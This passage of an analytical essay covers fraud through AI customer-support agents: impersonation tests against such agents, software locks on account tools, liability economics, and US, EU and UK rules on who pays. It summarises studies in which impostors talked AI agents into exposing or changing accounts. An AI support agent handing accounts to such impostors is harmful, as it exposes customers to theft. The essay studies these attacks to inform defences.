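The strongest argument for automation is that an AI support agent can apply the same check on every call, at any hour. The workers at Tracfone and US Mobile skipped the check altogether in nine calls out of 20. Criminals bribed Coinbase's support workers with cash, but they can't bribe a model that way, and a firm that needs fewer people to look at customer records has fewer people who could be bribed. A dishonest engineer who configures the agent could do more harm than a dishonest support worker, but there are fewer of these engineers and they are easier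 to watch.

Speed helps honest customers as well. Most people who ask to recover an account own it, and a slow or overly suspicious process makes them lose sales, messages and time. Of the million requests the firm receives a year, 990,000 are honest. If its support workers wrongly turn away 5% of these customers, and each waits two weeks to get back in, the customers lose about 690,000 days of access. At $1 per lost day, the lockouts cost nearly seven times as much as the $100,000 lost to fraud.

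The numbers are invented, but the proportion is plausible wherever honest requests far outnumber fraudulent ones. A firm that halved lockouts and doubled its fraud losses would leave its customers better off as a group, but the gain and the loss would fall on different people. Thousands of customers would each save a few dollars by getting back in quickly, while the potter would lose months of earnings unless the firm compensated her.

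There is little published evidence on whether current AI support agents turn away fewer honest customers than human agents do. Pai and Xian plan to add matched requests from genuine customers, but their published results cover only attacks, so an agent that was suspicious of everyone could score well. Firms have this information in their logs, but they publish resolution rates instead.

### Where the check sits

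Li and colleagues got the most useful result from these tests by keeping the same models and changing the software around them. When the agents could no longer view customer records directly, successful impersonation fell from as much as 18.0% to zero.

Their simulated bank resembles the simulated utility in *VAmoS Part Deux*, where the account tools stay locked until ordinary software has matched the caller's details. In the bank, a match produces a token, a temporary pass for that session, and the functions that show a balance or transfer money require it.

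The same arrangement would have stopped the nine SIM swaps at Tracfone and US Mobile, where workers forgot the check and the system let them proceed. Lee and colleagues recommended that carriers hide customer records from workers until the caller passes the check, and warned that training alone would not be enough. The risk of fraud depends less on whether a person or a model talks to the caller than on whether either can change the account without a passed check.

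Two weaknesses remain. First, a fraudster who has the right answers still gets in, as with the utility. The simulated bank suggested a pet's name or a city of birth as the security answer, and the zero rate presumably means the attackers never guessed it. Second, some decisions, such as whether a customer deserves a refund, need judgement that a fixed rule captures badly, though firms can still set software limits on what the agent may grant without a person's approval.

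The third weakness is the shared flaw. Moving the decision into one piece of code removes the scattered errors but makes every decision depend on that code, as in the Instagram case. A firm can test this code far more thoroughly than it can test a conversation, because a comparison of two addresses can go wrong in only so many ways. The firm still needs some protection against flaws the tests miss.

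One answer is to delay the change. Lee and colleagues suggested, as one response to failed checks, that carriers wait 24 hours before a SIM swap and message the customer in the meantime. Applied to every change of email address, such a delay would have given the potter a day to object, provided the notice went to her old address. It would also help the firm find and fix a flaw sooner. At the tenfold rate of attempts in the example, about 270 owners a day would receive notice of a change they had not requested, and if only one in ten complained, the firm would have 27 complaints by the next day. Honest customers who had lost access to their old address would have to wait a day longer.

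## The firm's choice when customers carry the losses

A firm that delays address changes by a day has to build the feature and answer customers who complain about the wait, and it may lose a few of them. Most of the thefts the delay prevents would have hurt someone other than the firm, so whether the firm adds the delay depends largely on how much of the loss it would otherwise pay.

Economists developed ways to analyse such choices in the 1970s, when they were studying car accidents and factory smoke. Guido Calabresi laid the groundwork in his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*, which Coleman, in *The Costs of the Costs of Accidents*, calls the most important work on tort theory (the theory of liability for harm) in fifty years. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, argued that when nobody can be sure an activity is worth its costs, the costs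 should fall on whoever can best weigh them against the benefits. In accidents, that is often the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. Brown (1973), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability*, expressed the problem in algebra.

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) gives the simplest model of this choice. Someone spends x on care, and an accident causing harm h happens with probability p(x). The social goal is to minimize x + p(x)h. A person who must pay for all the harm he causes faces that same sum, so he takes the right amount of care without being told to. A deploying firm that pays only part of its customers' fraud losses faces a smaller sum.

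### A firm that pays a share

Let the firm buy x units of care for each account, at a price of c per unit. A unit might be an extra security question or more staff time spent reading logs. The yearly chance of fraud on an account is p(x) = p₀e^(−kx), where p₀ is the chance with no care at all and k measures how quickly care reduces it. With k = 0.7, each unit cuts the remaining risk roughly in half. A fraud costs L in total, and the firm pays the share s of it, so the two sums are:

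- the firm minimises cx + s·p(x)·L
- society would minimise cx + p(x)·L

The firm keeps adding care as long as the next unit saves it more than c. A little more care lowers the chance of fraud at a rate of k·p(x) per unit, which saves the firm s·k·p(x)·L per unit. As the risk shrinks, so does the saving, and the firm stops when the saving has fallen to c. At that point s·k·p·L = c, so the fraud rate it chooses is

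p = c / (skL)

The socially optimal fraud rate is c/(kL). A firm that pays a share s of the losses chooses a rate 1/s times as high, so a firm that pays a tenth of the losses allows fraud at ten times the optimal rate.

As an invented example, suppose a unit of care costs 7 cents per account per year, k = 0.7, each fraud causes a $1,000 loss, and the chance of fraud is 1 in 100 if the firm does nothing.

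| Per account per year | Firm pays all losses | Firm pays a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on care | $0.46 | $0.23 |
| Chance of fraud | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Total fraud loss | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| Firm's part of that loss | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Care plus fraud, for everyone | $0.56 | $1.23 |

When the firm bears a tenth of the losses instead of all of them, it spends 23 cents less on care and other people lose 90 cents more. Its own fraud bill is 10 cents in both columns, because s·p·L equals c/k whatever the share. So a regulator who looked only at the fraud losses in the firm's accounts could not tell a careful firm from a careless one.

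The formula holds only when the firm buys some care (x > 0), which requires s to be greater than c/(kLp₀), or 1% with these numbers. If s were 0.5%, the formula would give a fraud rate of 1 in 50, but the firm would actually buy no care and the rate would stay at 1 in 100.

The factor of ten also depends on how quickly the returns to care diminish. If they diminished faster, so that fraud fell roughly in inverse proportion to spending, a firm that paid a tenth of the losses would have only about three times as much fraud as one that paid them all. Nobody has measured this relationship for customer support, so I trust the direction of the result more than its size.

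The share s is the fraction of losses the firm actually pays, which can differ from what its terms promise. If a firm refunds every proven theft in full but only one victim in five proves the theft, its share is 0.2.

### An invented firm automates its support

Firms often face a yes-or-no decision about a single safeguard. A second invented example shows how the firm's share of the losses affects that decision. A firm handles 1 million support contacts a year. Each costs $6 with a support worker and $1 with an AI support agent, so automation saves $5 million a year. With support workers, fraudsters hijack 200 accounts a year through support, at a loss of $8,000 each. With the AI agent, they hijack 1,200, which adds $8 million of losses. For $1 million a year, the firm can add a verification step, such as a software lock on the account tools, that keeps the number at 200.

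If the firm automates without the step, it gains (5 − 8s) million dollars. With the step, it gains 4 million dollars, whatever its share of the losses.

| Firm's share of losses (s) | Firm's gain without the step | Firm's gain with the step | What the firm does | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5.0m | $4.0m | Skips the step | −$3m |
| 0.1 | $4.2m | $4.0m | Skips the step | −$3m |
| 0.125 | $4.0m | $4.0m | Either | −$3m or $4m |
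| 0.25 | $3.0m | $4.0m | Buys the step | $4m |
| 1 | −$3.0m | $4.0m | Buys the step | $4m |

If the firm bears 10% of the fraud losses, it skips the step to gain an extra $0.2 million, and everyone else loses $7.2 million. If it bears more than 12.5%, it buys the step, and automation leaves society $4 million better off.

The harm here comes from the missing safeguard. A ban on AI support agents would prevent the $3 million loss but also give up the $4 million gain, and a firm that had to pay for every theft would still automate. If no safeguard were available, automating would be a mistake, and the firm would do it whenever it paid less than 62.5% of the losses.

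A firm buys a safeguard when the safeguard costs less than the firm's share of the losses prevented. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) derives much the same rule for AI agents in general. In its model, stepping in before an agent acts, for instance by sending the case to a person, is profitable exactly when the claim avoided is larger than the extra cost. The paper also notes that providers of agents often disclaim responsibility for indirect losses and leave users uncompensated, which makes the providers' share of those losses close to zero.

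A firm that bears a small share of the losses has enough reason to buy safeguards that cost little compared with the losses they prevent, but it needs to bear a larger share before more expensive ones are worth buying. If a second check cost $0.4 million and halved the remaining 200 takeovers, it would prevent $0.8 million of losses and be worth its cost to society. But a firm that pays a quarter of the losses would buy only the first check, because the second would save it only $0.2 million.

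Raising the firm's share of fraud losses to 1 can instead lead it to buy too many checks, because checks also lock out honest customers. Suppose a third check costs $0.1 million, prevents another 50 takeovers ($0.4 million in losses) and makes 40,000 honest customers wait two weeks each. At $1 per lost day, the waiting costs them $560,000. A firm that paid for all of the fraud and none of the waiting would buy this check, and society would be $260,000 worse off.

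### What the firm loses when customers leave

The firm in the example pays only refunds, but a real firm may also lose customers, staff time and reputation after a theft. Let r be the cost of these losses per theft. The firm then minimises cx + p(x)(sL + r), and its fraud rate falls to c/(k(sL + r)). These costs have the same effect as raising the firm's share s by r/L.

The lost business doesn't have to be large to change the firm's choice. When the invented firm refunds a tenth of the losses, the verification step costs it $0.2 million more than it saves. If each of the 1,000 extra takeovers also cost the firm more than $200 in lost business, it would buy the step without any change in the law. With no refunds, each takeover would have to cost it more than $1,000 in lost business.

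Some evidence suggests that firms do suffer in this way. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (Ahnert, Brolley and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding by Kamiya and colleagues that shareholders lose more after a successful cyberattack than the attack costs the company out of pocket. But investors may partly be expecting lawsuits and fines rather than lost trade. And a firm incurs r only if the victim knows whom to blame. The potter can see that someone has taken her account, but she can't easily tell whether support handed it over or malware on her laptop stole the password. She may therefore blame herself and stay with the firm.

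A firm may also have weak safeguards because it doesn't know where fraudsters will strike. Moore and Anderson (2011), in *Economics and Internet Security*, describe a model by Böhme and Moore in which a firm has many possible weak points and can't tell which is the weakest. It can then be rational for the firm to protect little, wait for an attack and repair whatever broke. In that model, uncertainty alone leads the firm to spend too little, even though it bears every loss itself.

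This fits the Instagram thefts rather well. Meta is unlikely to have left out the email check to save money, since the check would have cost almost nothing. But the wait-and-repair strategy depends on the firm hearing about the damage. A firm's accountants notice when a theft takes its money, but the firm learns of a stolen customer account only if somebody complains and somebody at the firm connects the complaints, which seems to have taken Meta 44 days. So bearing a low share of the losses can also delay a firm's discovery of a fault it never chose to have.

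### Would informed customers demand safety?

Some economists would object that the firm still has reason to count the other $7.2 million. If customers know that a firm's support is easy to fool, they will insist on a lower price or go to a competitor, and the firm will lose revenue.

The arithmetic supports this argument. Suppose the invented firm has 2 million customers, and nobody else loses anything. The verification step saves each customer an average of $3.60 a year and costs the firm a net $0.2 million, or 10 cents per customer. A rival could add the step, charge 50 cents more, earn a better profit and still leave its customers $3.10 better off. Every firm would soon add the step, so no law would be necessary. Shavell proves the general result that if customers know the risk at each firm, they compare full prices (the price plus the expected loss), and sellers take the right amount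 of care even if they are not liable.

When customers carry the losses, a firm can charge more for preventing fraud only if customers know the risk at that particular firm. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, illustrates this with restaurants. Diners may know accurately how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning but be unable to tell a clean kitchen from a dirty one. A restaurant that cleaned its kitchen could not charge more, because diners would see only the higher price, so restaurants would leave their kitchens dirty. Customers could likewise know that AI support agents sometimes let impostors through but be unable to identify and reward a firm whose agent does not.

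The Cambridge computer scientist Anderson makes the same point in *Why Information Security is Hard*, using the economist George Akerlof's example of used cars. Of 200 cars for sale, half are worth $3,000 and half $1,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers won't pay more than the average of $2,000, so the owners of good cars withdraw them and only bad ones remain. Moore and Anderson apply this to security products, where buyers who cannot judge a vendor's claims refuse to pay extra for quality, so vendors spend their money on marketing.

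Customers notice the inconvenience of a security check every time they call, but they almost never see its benefit. A firm that asks four questions feels slower than one that asks two, so competition for customers can push firms towards weaker checks even when every customer would, if fully informed, choose stronger ones. Publishing the details of the checks would help customers compare firms but also help fraudsters prepare.

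In their Bank of Canada working paper, Ahnert and colleagues model an attacker who first decides how to split the damage between a firm and its clients. Firms then choose their security spending and fees, clients choose a firm, and the attacker decides how hard to attack. If clients can't see the security spending, the attacker targets only the clients, firms spend nothing and every attack succeeds. If clients can see it, they pay for protection, and firms spend as much as a planner who could not control the attacker would want.

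They also examined security ratings, which a firm can buy to prove how much it spends on security. Ratings help only partly, because the attacker adapts. He shifts just enough of the damage onto firms that they protect themselves a little and none of them finds the rating worth buying. If the attacker keeps everything he steals and pays as much per unit of attack as the firm pays per unit of defence, their formulas imply that attacks succeed half the time when clients see the firm's spending and always when they don't. With a rating that adds a tenth to the cost of security, attacks succeed about 65% of the time. Either a minimum standard or full liability for clients' losses brings the success rate back to one half.

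Real firms spend something on preventing fraud, and real clients see somewhat more than the model assumes. The model also fixes the total amount of business, so clients who expect theft still have to use one of the firms. I mainly conclude from the model that fraud will move towards whichever losses the firm does not pay.

Even well-informed customers may have little leverage over the firm. Instagram charges its users nothing, so they cannot demand a lower price and can withhold only their attention. The advertisers who pay lose little when someone steals a user's account. Moore and Anderson describe a similar pattern in software platforms, which must attract outside developers as well as users. Security makes more work for developers, so platforms tend to neglect security until they dominate their markets.

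Leaving is also hard. The potter would have to persuade 8,000 followers to move with her, and she would not attempt that to save $3.60 a year. Anderson reports a result from network economics that a firm's customer base should be worth about as much as it would cost those customers to switch. A firm that makes leaving harder can therefore raise its value while weakening the threat of customers leaving, which was supposed to keep it careful.

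The calculation also assumed that only customers lose. If a quarter of the losses fall on outsiders such as the potter's followers, perfectly informed customers would bargain as if each theft cost a quarter less than it does, and the fraud rate would settle only a third above the best one. If outsiders bear nine tenths, the rate is again ten times too high, however well informed the customers are. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, makes this point about data breaches, where pressure from customers fails if most of the people harmed are not customers. According to the Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), a White House report, externalities may make it rational for companies to invest too little in security.

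The best version of the market argument relies on a guarantee. Customers who can't inspect a firm's verification step can still buy a promise of full refunds, and a firm that has made that promise has good reason to check carefully. In the invented firm, a guarantee would raise the firm's costs by about 82 cents per customer, for the verification step and the remaining refunds, and save each customer $4.32 in uncompensated losses, so nearly everyone should want it.

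Shavell explains that customers who underestimate a risk might not buy a guarantee against it, because they find it too expensive. A customer who thinks account takeover is a tenth as likely as it really is would value the guarantee at 43 cents and refuse to pay 82 cents for it. Most people have never lost an account, so it seems plausible that many underestimate the risk, though it is hard to be sure. Firms also have reason to hesitate, because a guarantee invites moral hazard and false claims.

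### The customer's own care

Customers can also prevent fraud, though the analysis so far has considered only the firm's efforts. For some kinds of theft, customers are better placed than the firm. Checks at the support desk don't stop thieves who buy stolen passwords or trick people into typing them into fake websites. Two-factor authentication usually keeps these thieves out of the account, if the customer switches it on.

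Shavell extends the model by letting the victim also choose a level of care, y. The probability of harm becomes p(x, y), and the social goal is to minimize x + y + p(x, y)h. If the injurer always pays in full, he takes the right care, but the victim chooses y = 0 because of moral hazard.

The potter's account is worth more to thieves than most. Suppose she has a 1 in 500 chance each year of losing $8,000 through a stolen password, an expected loss of $16. A second factor would stop 90% of these thefts, reducing her expected loss by $14.40. She dislikes having to find her phone every time she logs in and would pay $5 a year to avoid it.

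If she bears her own losses, she switches it on. If the platform refunds everything, she leaves it off, which saves her $5 of bother a year and costs the platform $14.40. If they split the losses, she switches it on as long as the platform's share is below about 65%. The invented firm needed a share above 12.5% to buy its verification step, so any share between 12.5% and about 65% would make both of them careful.

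That range of splits exists because the firm and the customer each face a single yes-or-no choice about taking care. When care can vary in small steps, no split leads both to take the best amount, because each does so only when bearing the whole loss.

Even a full refund doesn't give the potter back her lost days or make her messages private again. If a quarter of the $8,000 is harm of that kind, using the second factor still saves her $3.60 a year in expected harm when the platform promises full refunds. She won't use it if she values the nuisance at $5 a year, but she would if she valued it at less than $3.60. How much refunds change people's behaviour is therefore an empirical question, and Britain's experience with scam refunds provides some evidence.

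The legal rule of contributory negligence addresses this problem. In Shavell's version, the injurer pays for all harm unless the victim took less than reasonable care, in which case the victim bears the loss. Customers then have a reason to take reasonable care. Once they all do, the firm expects to pay for every theft that still happens, so it takes the right level of care as well. Brown first established results of this kind.

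The same rule would have failed badly in the Instagram case. According to Meta, the thieves could log in only where the owner had not switched on a second factor. If a court had treated using a second factor as reasonable care, every victim would have been at fault, and Meta would have owed nothing for its own bug. The rule works in theory because everyone takes the required care. When many people don't, the firm can ignore the risk to those customers, and thieves will look for them.

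Comparative negligence avoids this sudden shift in liability by dividing the loss when both sides were careless, with more falling on whoever fell further short of due care. In Shavell's model, it gives the same incentives as the stricter rule if everyone behaves well and more sensible results if they don't. It is harder for a court to apply, because the court has to judge how careful each side was and should have been.

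Whether the customer's precautions work also depends on the firm's. If the support agent can switch off the second factor for anyone who claims to have lost a phone, the potter's $5 of bother doesn't protect her from an impostor who contacts support, and a court that blamed her for going without it would be faulting her for skipping a useless precaution. As Shavell notes, the idea of a least-cost avoider assumes that either party could prevent the accident alone. Here the customer can prevent it only if the firm also takes care.

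Calabresi and Melamed also consider cases where nobody is sure who can avoid a loss most cheaply. They would put the cost on the party that can most easily get the other to act. In customer support, that party is clearly the platform. It can switch on the second factor by default, prompt every user with a single screen, or offer a small discount to those who use it. Its two million customers have no comparable way to make it fix its verification step.

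Shavell mentions one arrangement that would give both sides the full incentive to take care, in which the firm pays the state for the harm it causes and the victims bear their own losses. The platform would then check identities as carefully as if it owed the potter every dollar. The potter would turn on two-factor authentication, but she would get none of her stolen earnings back.

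## Who pays today, by kind of account

Current law has no such arrangement for stolen accounts. It usually puts most of the loss on one party, and which party depends more on what the account held and how the thief got it out than on who was careless.

How much a customer recovers from the same fraud depends on the kind of account. Suppose a fraudster persuades a firm's AI support agent to put a new phone number and email address on a customer's account, then resets the password and takes $8,000 or whatever else the account holds. The customer never spoke to the agent. At an American bank, she would normally get nearly all the money back. At an American crypto exchange, she might get none back, and on a social network, she may struggle to prove a loss that a court would recognize.

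### American bank accounts

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act (EFTA) of 1978 protects American consumers when money leaves their accounts electronically, and federal rules called Regulation E give the details. Both cover debit cards, cash machines, direct debits and payment apps such as Zelle, which lets customers of different banks pay each other within minutes.

Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The fraudster's $8,000 transfer fits that definition. So does a transfer made with a login code that a thief tricked the customer into reading out, according to the *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes these rules.

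The fraudster could also skip the login and ask the AI support agent to send the money. Under the Federal Reserve's edition of the *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation E*, the customer owes nothing for an erroneous or fraudulent transfer that a bank's employee initiates, even though the definition of an unauthorised transfer excludes transfers started by the bank or its employee. Neither text mentions software, but it would be odd if the customer owed more because the bank had replaced the employee with an AI.

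How much of a theft the customer must bear depends on how fast she reports it. The limits in eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* start from the loss or theft of an access device, which means a card, a code or another way into the account:

- If she reports within two business days of learning of the loss, she owes at most $50.
- If she takes longer, she owes at most $500.
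- If she has still not reported 60 days after the bank sent the first statement showing a theft, she also owes the full amount of any later thefts until she does.

To charge a customer more than $50, the bank has to show that an earlier report would have prevented the later thefts. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) gives the example of a customer who knows on Monday that her debit card is gone. A thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, and she calls the bank on Friday. She owes $50 of the first theft and $450 of the second, and the bank bears the other $200. If she had called on Wednesday, she would have owed $50 in total.

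In the support fraud, the customer has not lost a card or given away a code. Benton explains that when a theft involves no access device, the customer owes nothing for transfers up to the 60-day deadline. Even if the password the fraudster set counts as an access device, she never received it, and a bank can charge her only for a device she has accepted, for example by requesting and receiving it or by using it. On a plain reading she owes nothing if she reports in time, although no court appears to have ruled on a theft through an AI support agent.

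The reporting deadline is the weak point in the customer's protection. The 60 days run from the day the bank sends the statement, and if the fraudster has changed her email address, the statement may go to him. Regulation E requires banks to extend the deadline in extenuating circumstances, and its commentary gives hospital stays and long trips as examples. A diverted statement seems at least as good a reason, but she would have to argue for it. The rules on how she reports are more lenient. Notice counts once she has taken reasonable steps to give it, whether or not a particular employee receives it, so a report to the bank's AI support agent should count even if the agent mishandles it.

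Banks can't avoid these limits by contract or by blaming the customer. Someone who writes her PIN on her debit card owes no more than anyone else. A bank that pays $7,950 of an $8,000 theft bears more than 99% of the loss, far above the 12.5% at which the hypothetical firm in the earlier model bought its verification step. Banks' actual share is lower because some customers never notice a theft and some banks reject valid claims. The CFPB found that one institution had summarily refused disputes whenever the customer had dealt with the same merchant before.

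These protections may not cover the potter. Regulation E protects accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes, and her shop's earnings are business money. Small businesses have to rely on their contracts and on the state law that also governs wires.

### Wire transfers and the Citibank case

Criminals who take over bank accounts often wire the money out. In November 2025 the FBI said it had received more than 5,100 account takeover complaints since January, with losses of over $262 million, according to American Banker's *Banks face new risks as account takeover fraud spikes 250%*. That is about $51,000 per complaint. Many of the thieves posed as the bank's support staff.

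Regulation E does not cover transfers over Fedwire and similar networks used mainly by banks and businesses, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.3 Coverage* sets out. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, covers them instead. Under Article 4A, courts ask whether the bank had commercially reasonable security procedures and followed them in good faith, according to Mayer Brown's *Second Circuit Poised to Rule on What Law Applies to Consumer Wire Fraud* (2025). If it did, the customer normally bears the loss, even if the customer never gave the order.

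Under an exception in Article 4A, the customer gets her money back if she can prove that the thief obtained neither access nor useful information from a source she controlled. Here the bank's own agent gave him access. But he passed the agent's identity check with her name, address and phone number, and she would have to prove that he did not find them on a page she runs. She could also argue that no security procedure is commercially reasonable if a chat agent can replace the credentials it depends on.

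Banks write their contracts with this test in mind. Under Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers*, the customer accepts the security procedure as commercially reasonable. As far as the law permits, she is also bound by requests in her name "whether or not authorized", provided Citibank acted in good faith and followed the agreement. A November 2026 update adds that she is responsible for instructions from any AI agent she uses, even if the agent goes beyond what she told it to do. The EFTA voids any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it, so these clauses have force only where the EFTA does not apply.

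New York's attorney general, Letitia James, is trying to bring online wires under the EFTA through a suit over wire thefts from Citibank customers. In January 2025 the district judge, Oetken, refused to dismiss the EFTA claim. His *Opinion and Order* holds that the exclusion for wires does not rule out liability when a fraudulent payment order debits a consumer's account. In September 2025 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, agreed to review that point before trial, according to Orrick's *Second Circuit to review whether EFTA covers online wire transfers* (2025).

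The two sides disagree about how many transfers an online wire contains. New York counts two, a debit that the customer orders from her account on a website and then a wire between banks, and it says only the wire is excluded from Regulation E. Citibank counts one transfer from start to finish. Cozen O'Connor's *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies to Online Wire Transfers* (2026) notes that the exclusion is worded narrowly, referring to transfers that financial institutions make over interbank services, which helps New York. But courts and regulators have treated consumer wires as outside Regulation E for decades, and courts in California have rejected New York's reading.

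The official commentary partly supports each side. It treats some payments as two transfers, so when money reaches a bank by Fedwire and then moves into a consumer's account through the ordinary clearing system, Regulation E covers the second transfer. But the commentary also excludes Fedwire payments that a customer orders by telephone, and it is hard to see a principled reason to treat online orders differently.

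The judges heard the case on 6 April 2026 and "seemed responsive" to Citibank, according to *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'* (Perera, 2026). Questions at a hearing are weak evidence of the result, and no ruling appears to have come out by early December. If New York wins, banks in the Second Circuit's three states would have to investigate disputed online wires within fixed deadlines and refund those that prove unauthorised. For now, a customer has much less protection if a thief sends the $8,000 by wire than if the thief sends it through Zelle.

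### Payments that the customer sends

Regulation E protects a customer only if someone else started the transfer. Bankers Compliance's *Regulation E* explains that a customer who pressed "send" authorised the payment, even if a fraudster tricked her. Suppose a caller pretends to be from her bank's fraud team. If he gets her login code and moves $2,000 himself, the bank owes her a refund, but if he persuades her to move the money to a "safe account", she bears the loss. In Britain, a reimbursement requirement makes payment firms refund most victims in the second case.

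The potter's followers made the bank transfers themselves, so American law does not require their banks to refund them. The platform that let the fraudster in has no duty to them under Regulation E either.

American authorities have tried to change this by suing over the Zelle payment network. The CFPB sued its operator, Early Warning Services, and three of the banks that own it, but dropped the case in March 2025 after the change of administration. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, filed her own suit that August, as Fortune (2025) reported. She alleges that the operator left out critical safety features, which let fraudsters steal more than $1 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Says Zelle Must Face New York AG's Suit Over 'Rampant' Fraud* (2026).

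On 20 July 2026 Justice Phaedra Perry-Bond, a New York trial judge, let almost all of that suit proceed. She rejected the defence that Zelle only runs a network and is not responsible for other people's crimes, because the state accuses the operator of its own misconduct in designing, monitoring and marketing the service. At this stage a judge must assume the state's allegations are true, so Consumer Finance Monitor's *New York Court Refuses to Dismiss Attorney General's Sweeping Fraud Case* (2026) warns against treating the decision as new law on liability. Early Warning Services said it would appeal.

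James relies on state laws against deception, which apply to far more businesses than Regulation E does. If she wins, the same argument could apply to a firm that advertised its AI support as secure while knowing that the AI let impostors through.

Individual customers are also suing. *Should a bank ever be liable when a customer gets scammed?* (Place, 2026) describes a 76-year-old PNC Bank customer who lost $390,000 to a scam involving gold coins and a fake antivirus bill. PNC says it had no obligation to step in, but a state judge has let the case go forward. Neither the Zelle suit nor this one has yet given a victim the right to a refund.

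### European banks refund first

In the EU, a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after it learns of the theft. The customer may have to bear up to €50, or the whole loss if she acted with gross negligence. Many banks accused the customer of gross negligence and refused to pay until she sued.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ended that practice on 15 October 2026 with its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25*. In that case, a Polish woman was selling something online when a supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website. She typed in her login details, and the thief took about €700. She told the bank the next day, and it refused to refund her because she had not kept her details safe.

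The Court held that the bank had to refund her first. The bank may refuse only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the customer herself committed fraud and reports those grounds to the national authority. Afterwards it can demand the money back if it proves that she was grossly negligent.

The ruling doesn't change the final legal division of the loss, but it changes who has to sue, which can decide small cases. Suppose suing over €700 would cost either side €500 that they can't recover, and the chance of winning is one half. The expected recovery is €350, less than the cost of suing, so nobody sues and whoever is holding the money keeps it. Before the ruling that was often the bank, and now it is the customer. In such cases, the bank's effective share of the loss rises from nothing to nearly everything.

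Banks will also lose some money to customers who were careless, or who lied and whose lies the bank could not document within a day. This matters little for the support fraud, because the customer did not hand over her login details and the bank has no gross negligence to prove. The EU's payments directive also removes even the €50 charge when the loss was caused by an employee or agent of the bank, or by a company to which it outsourced the work. A vendor that runs the AI support agent seems to be such a company.

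Britain wrote the same directive into its Payment Services Regulations 2017 before it left the EU, with a limit of £35. The new ruling does not bind British courts, but the British regulations set the same next-day deadline, and a customer whose bank refuses a refund can complain for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service. If the fraudster tricks an EU customer into sending the money herself, she usually still bears the loss, though the EU's pending Payment Services Regulation would entitle some of these victims to a refund.

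### Brokerage and crypto accounts

If the $8,000 is in shares, Regulation E doesn't cover the thief's sale of them, because it excludes transfers whose main purpose is to buy or sell regulated securities. It is less clear whether the regulation covers the later withdrawal of the cash, since a withdrawal is not a purchase or sale.

Customers of American brokers have another protection in Article 8 of the Uniform Commercial Code. A broker that transfers securities on an order from someone with no right to give it must restore them to the customer. Brokers' terms weaken this protection by treating any order with the right password as the customer's own. But Charles Schwab and Fidelity both advertise guarantees to refund losses from unauthorised activity, subject to conditions. The market argument predicts this kind of promise, and these firms' customers have a lot to lose and can move their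 money fairly easily.

Crypto customers have less protection, and courts disagree on whether the EFTA covers them. In *Rider v. Uphold* (2023), a federal judge in New York held that cryptocurrency can count as "funds" under the act. Later that year, another judge in the same court dismissed a claim in *Yuille v. Uphold* because the customer held his coins as an investment and the act protects accounts for personal or household use. The CFPB proposed extending Regulation E to some crypto accounts in January 2025 but withdrew the proposal in May.

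Stolen cryptocurrency is also harder to recover than money stolen from a bank account, because nobody can reverse a transfer on a public blockchain. So American customers usually depend on the exchange's terms or on a voluntary refund, such as Coinbase's in 2025.

In the EU, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation makes a firm that holds customers' coins liable if customers lose the coins, or access to them, through an incident attributable to the firm. The firm's liability is capped at the coins' market value when they were lost. The firm is not liable if it shows that the event arose independently of its service, but that would be hard to argue if someone took over an account through the firm's own support chat. Britain's regime for crypto firms is not due to start until October 2027, so for now British customers rely mainly on their contracts and general consumer law.

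### Phone numbers

The loss from a SIM swap falls on the accounts that the stolen phone number unlocks. If the thief empties a bank account, the bank usually owes the refund and the phone carrier bears almost none of the loss, even though the carrier's mistake allowed the theft. If he steals cryptocurrency, the customer has to pursue the carrier for the loss herself.

A few victims with very large losses have taken their carriers to court or arbitration. In a 2018 SIM swap, thieves took $24 million in cryptocurrency from the investor Michael Terpin. He sued AT&T and lost in the trial court, but in September 2024 a federal appeals court revived only his claim under the law that requires carriers to protect customer information. In March 2025 lawyers for another victim announced that an arbitrator had ordered T-Mobile to pay $33 million. Few people would spend years on a case over $8,000, and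 carriers' contracts generally require private arbitration, where customers can't combine their claims.

### Accounts that hold no money

For social media, email and shop accounts, who pays depends first on the contract. Facebook's American terms limit Meta's liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid Meta in the past year. A court might refuse to enforce the limit if Meta was seriously careless, but if the limit holds, a user of the free service who loses $8,000 can recover at most $100, or 1.25% of the loss. The invented firm would skip its verification step if it bore only that share of losses.

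Shop accounts often have better protection than their terms suggest. If a thief orders goods with a saved card, card payment law applies, and the customer gets most or all of the money back. The customer has no such right to recover stolen loyalty points or store credit.

When a firm's terms offer no compensation, victims turn to data-breach law, which in the United States mostly requires firms to notify people of a breach. No state's notification law required Meta to pay its Instagram victims. California also lets people claim roughly $100 to $800 each, without proof of loss, when poor security lets thieves take certain data, such as an email address together with a password that opens the account. A thief who resets a password never learns the old one, so Meta could argue that this law doesn't cover what happened on Instagram.

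Proving loss is the main obstacle elsewhere in American law. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the credit files of 8,185 people had wrongly flagged them as possible terrorists. The Supreme Court let only the 1,853 whose files the company had sent to others claim damages in federal court, because the rest had suffered no concrete harm. An Instagram victim whose account a thief actually entered has a stronger case. But the victim can hardly show what the thief read if the firm doesn't know, as Meta said it didn't.

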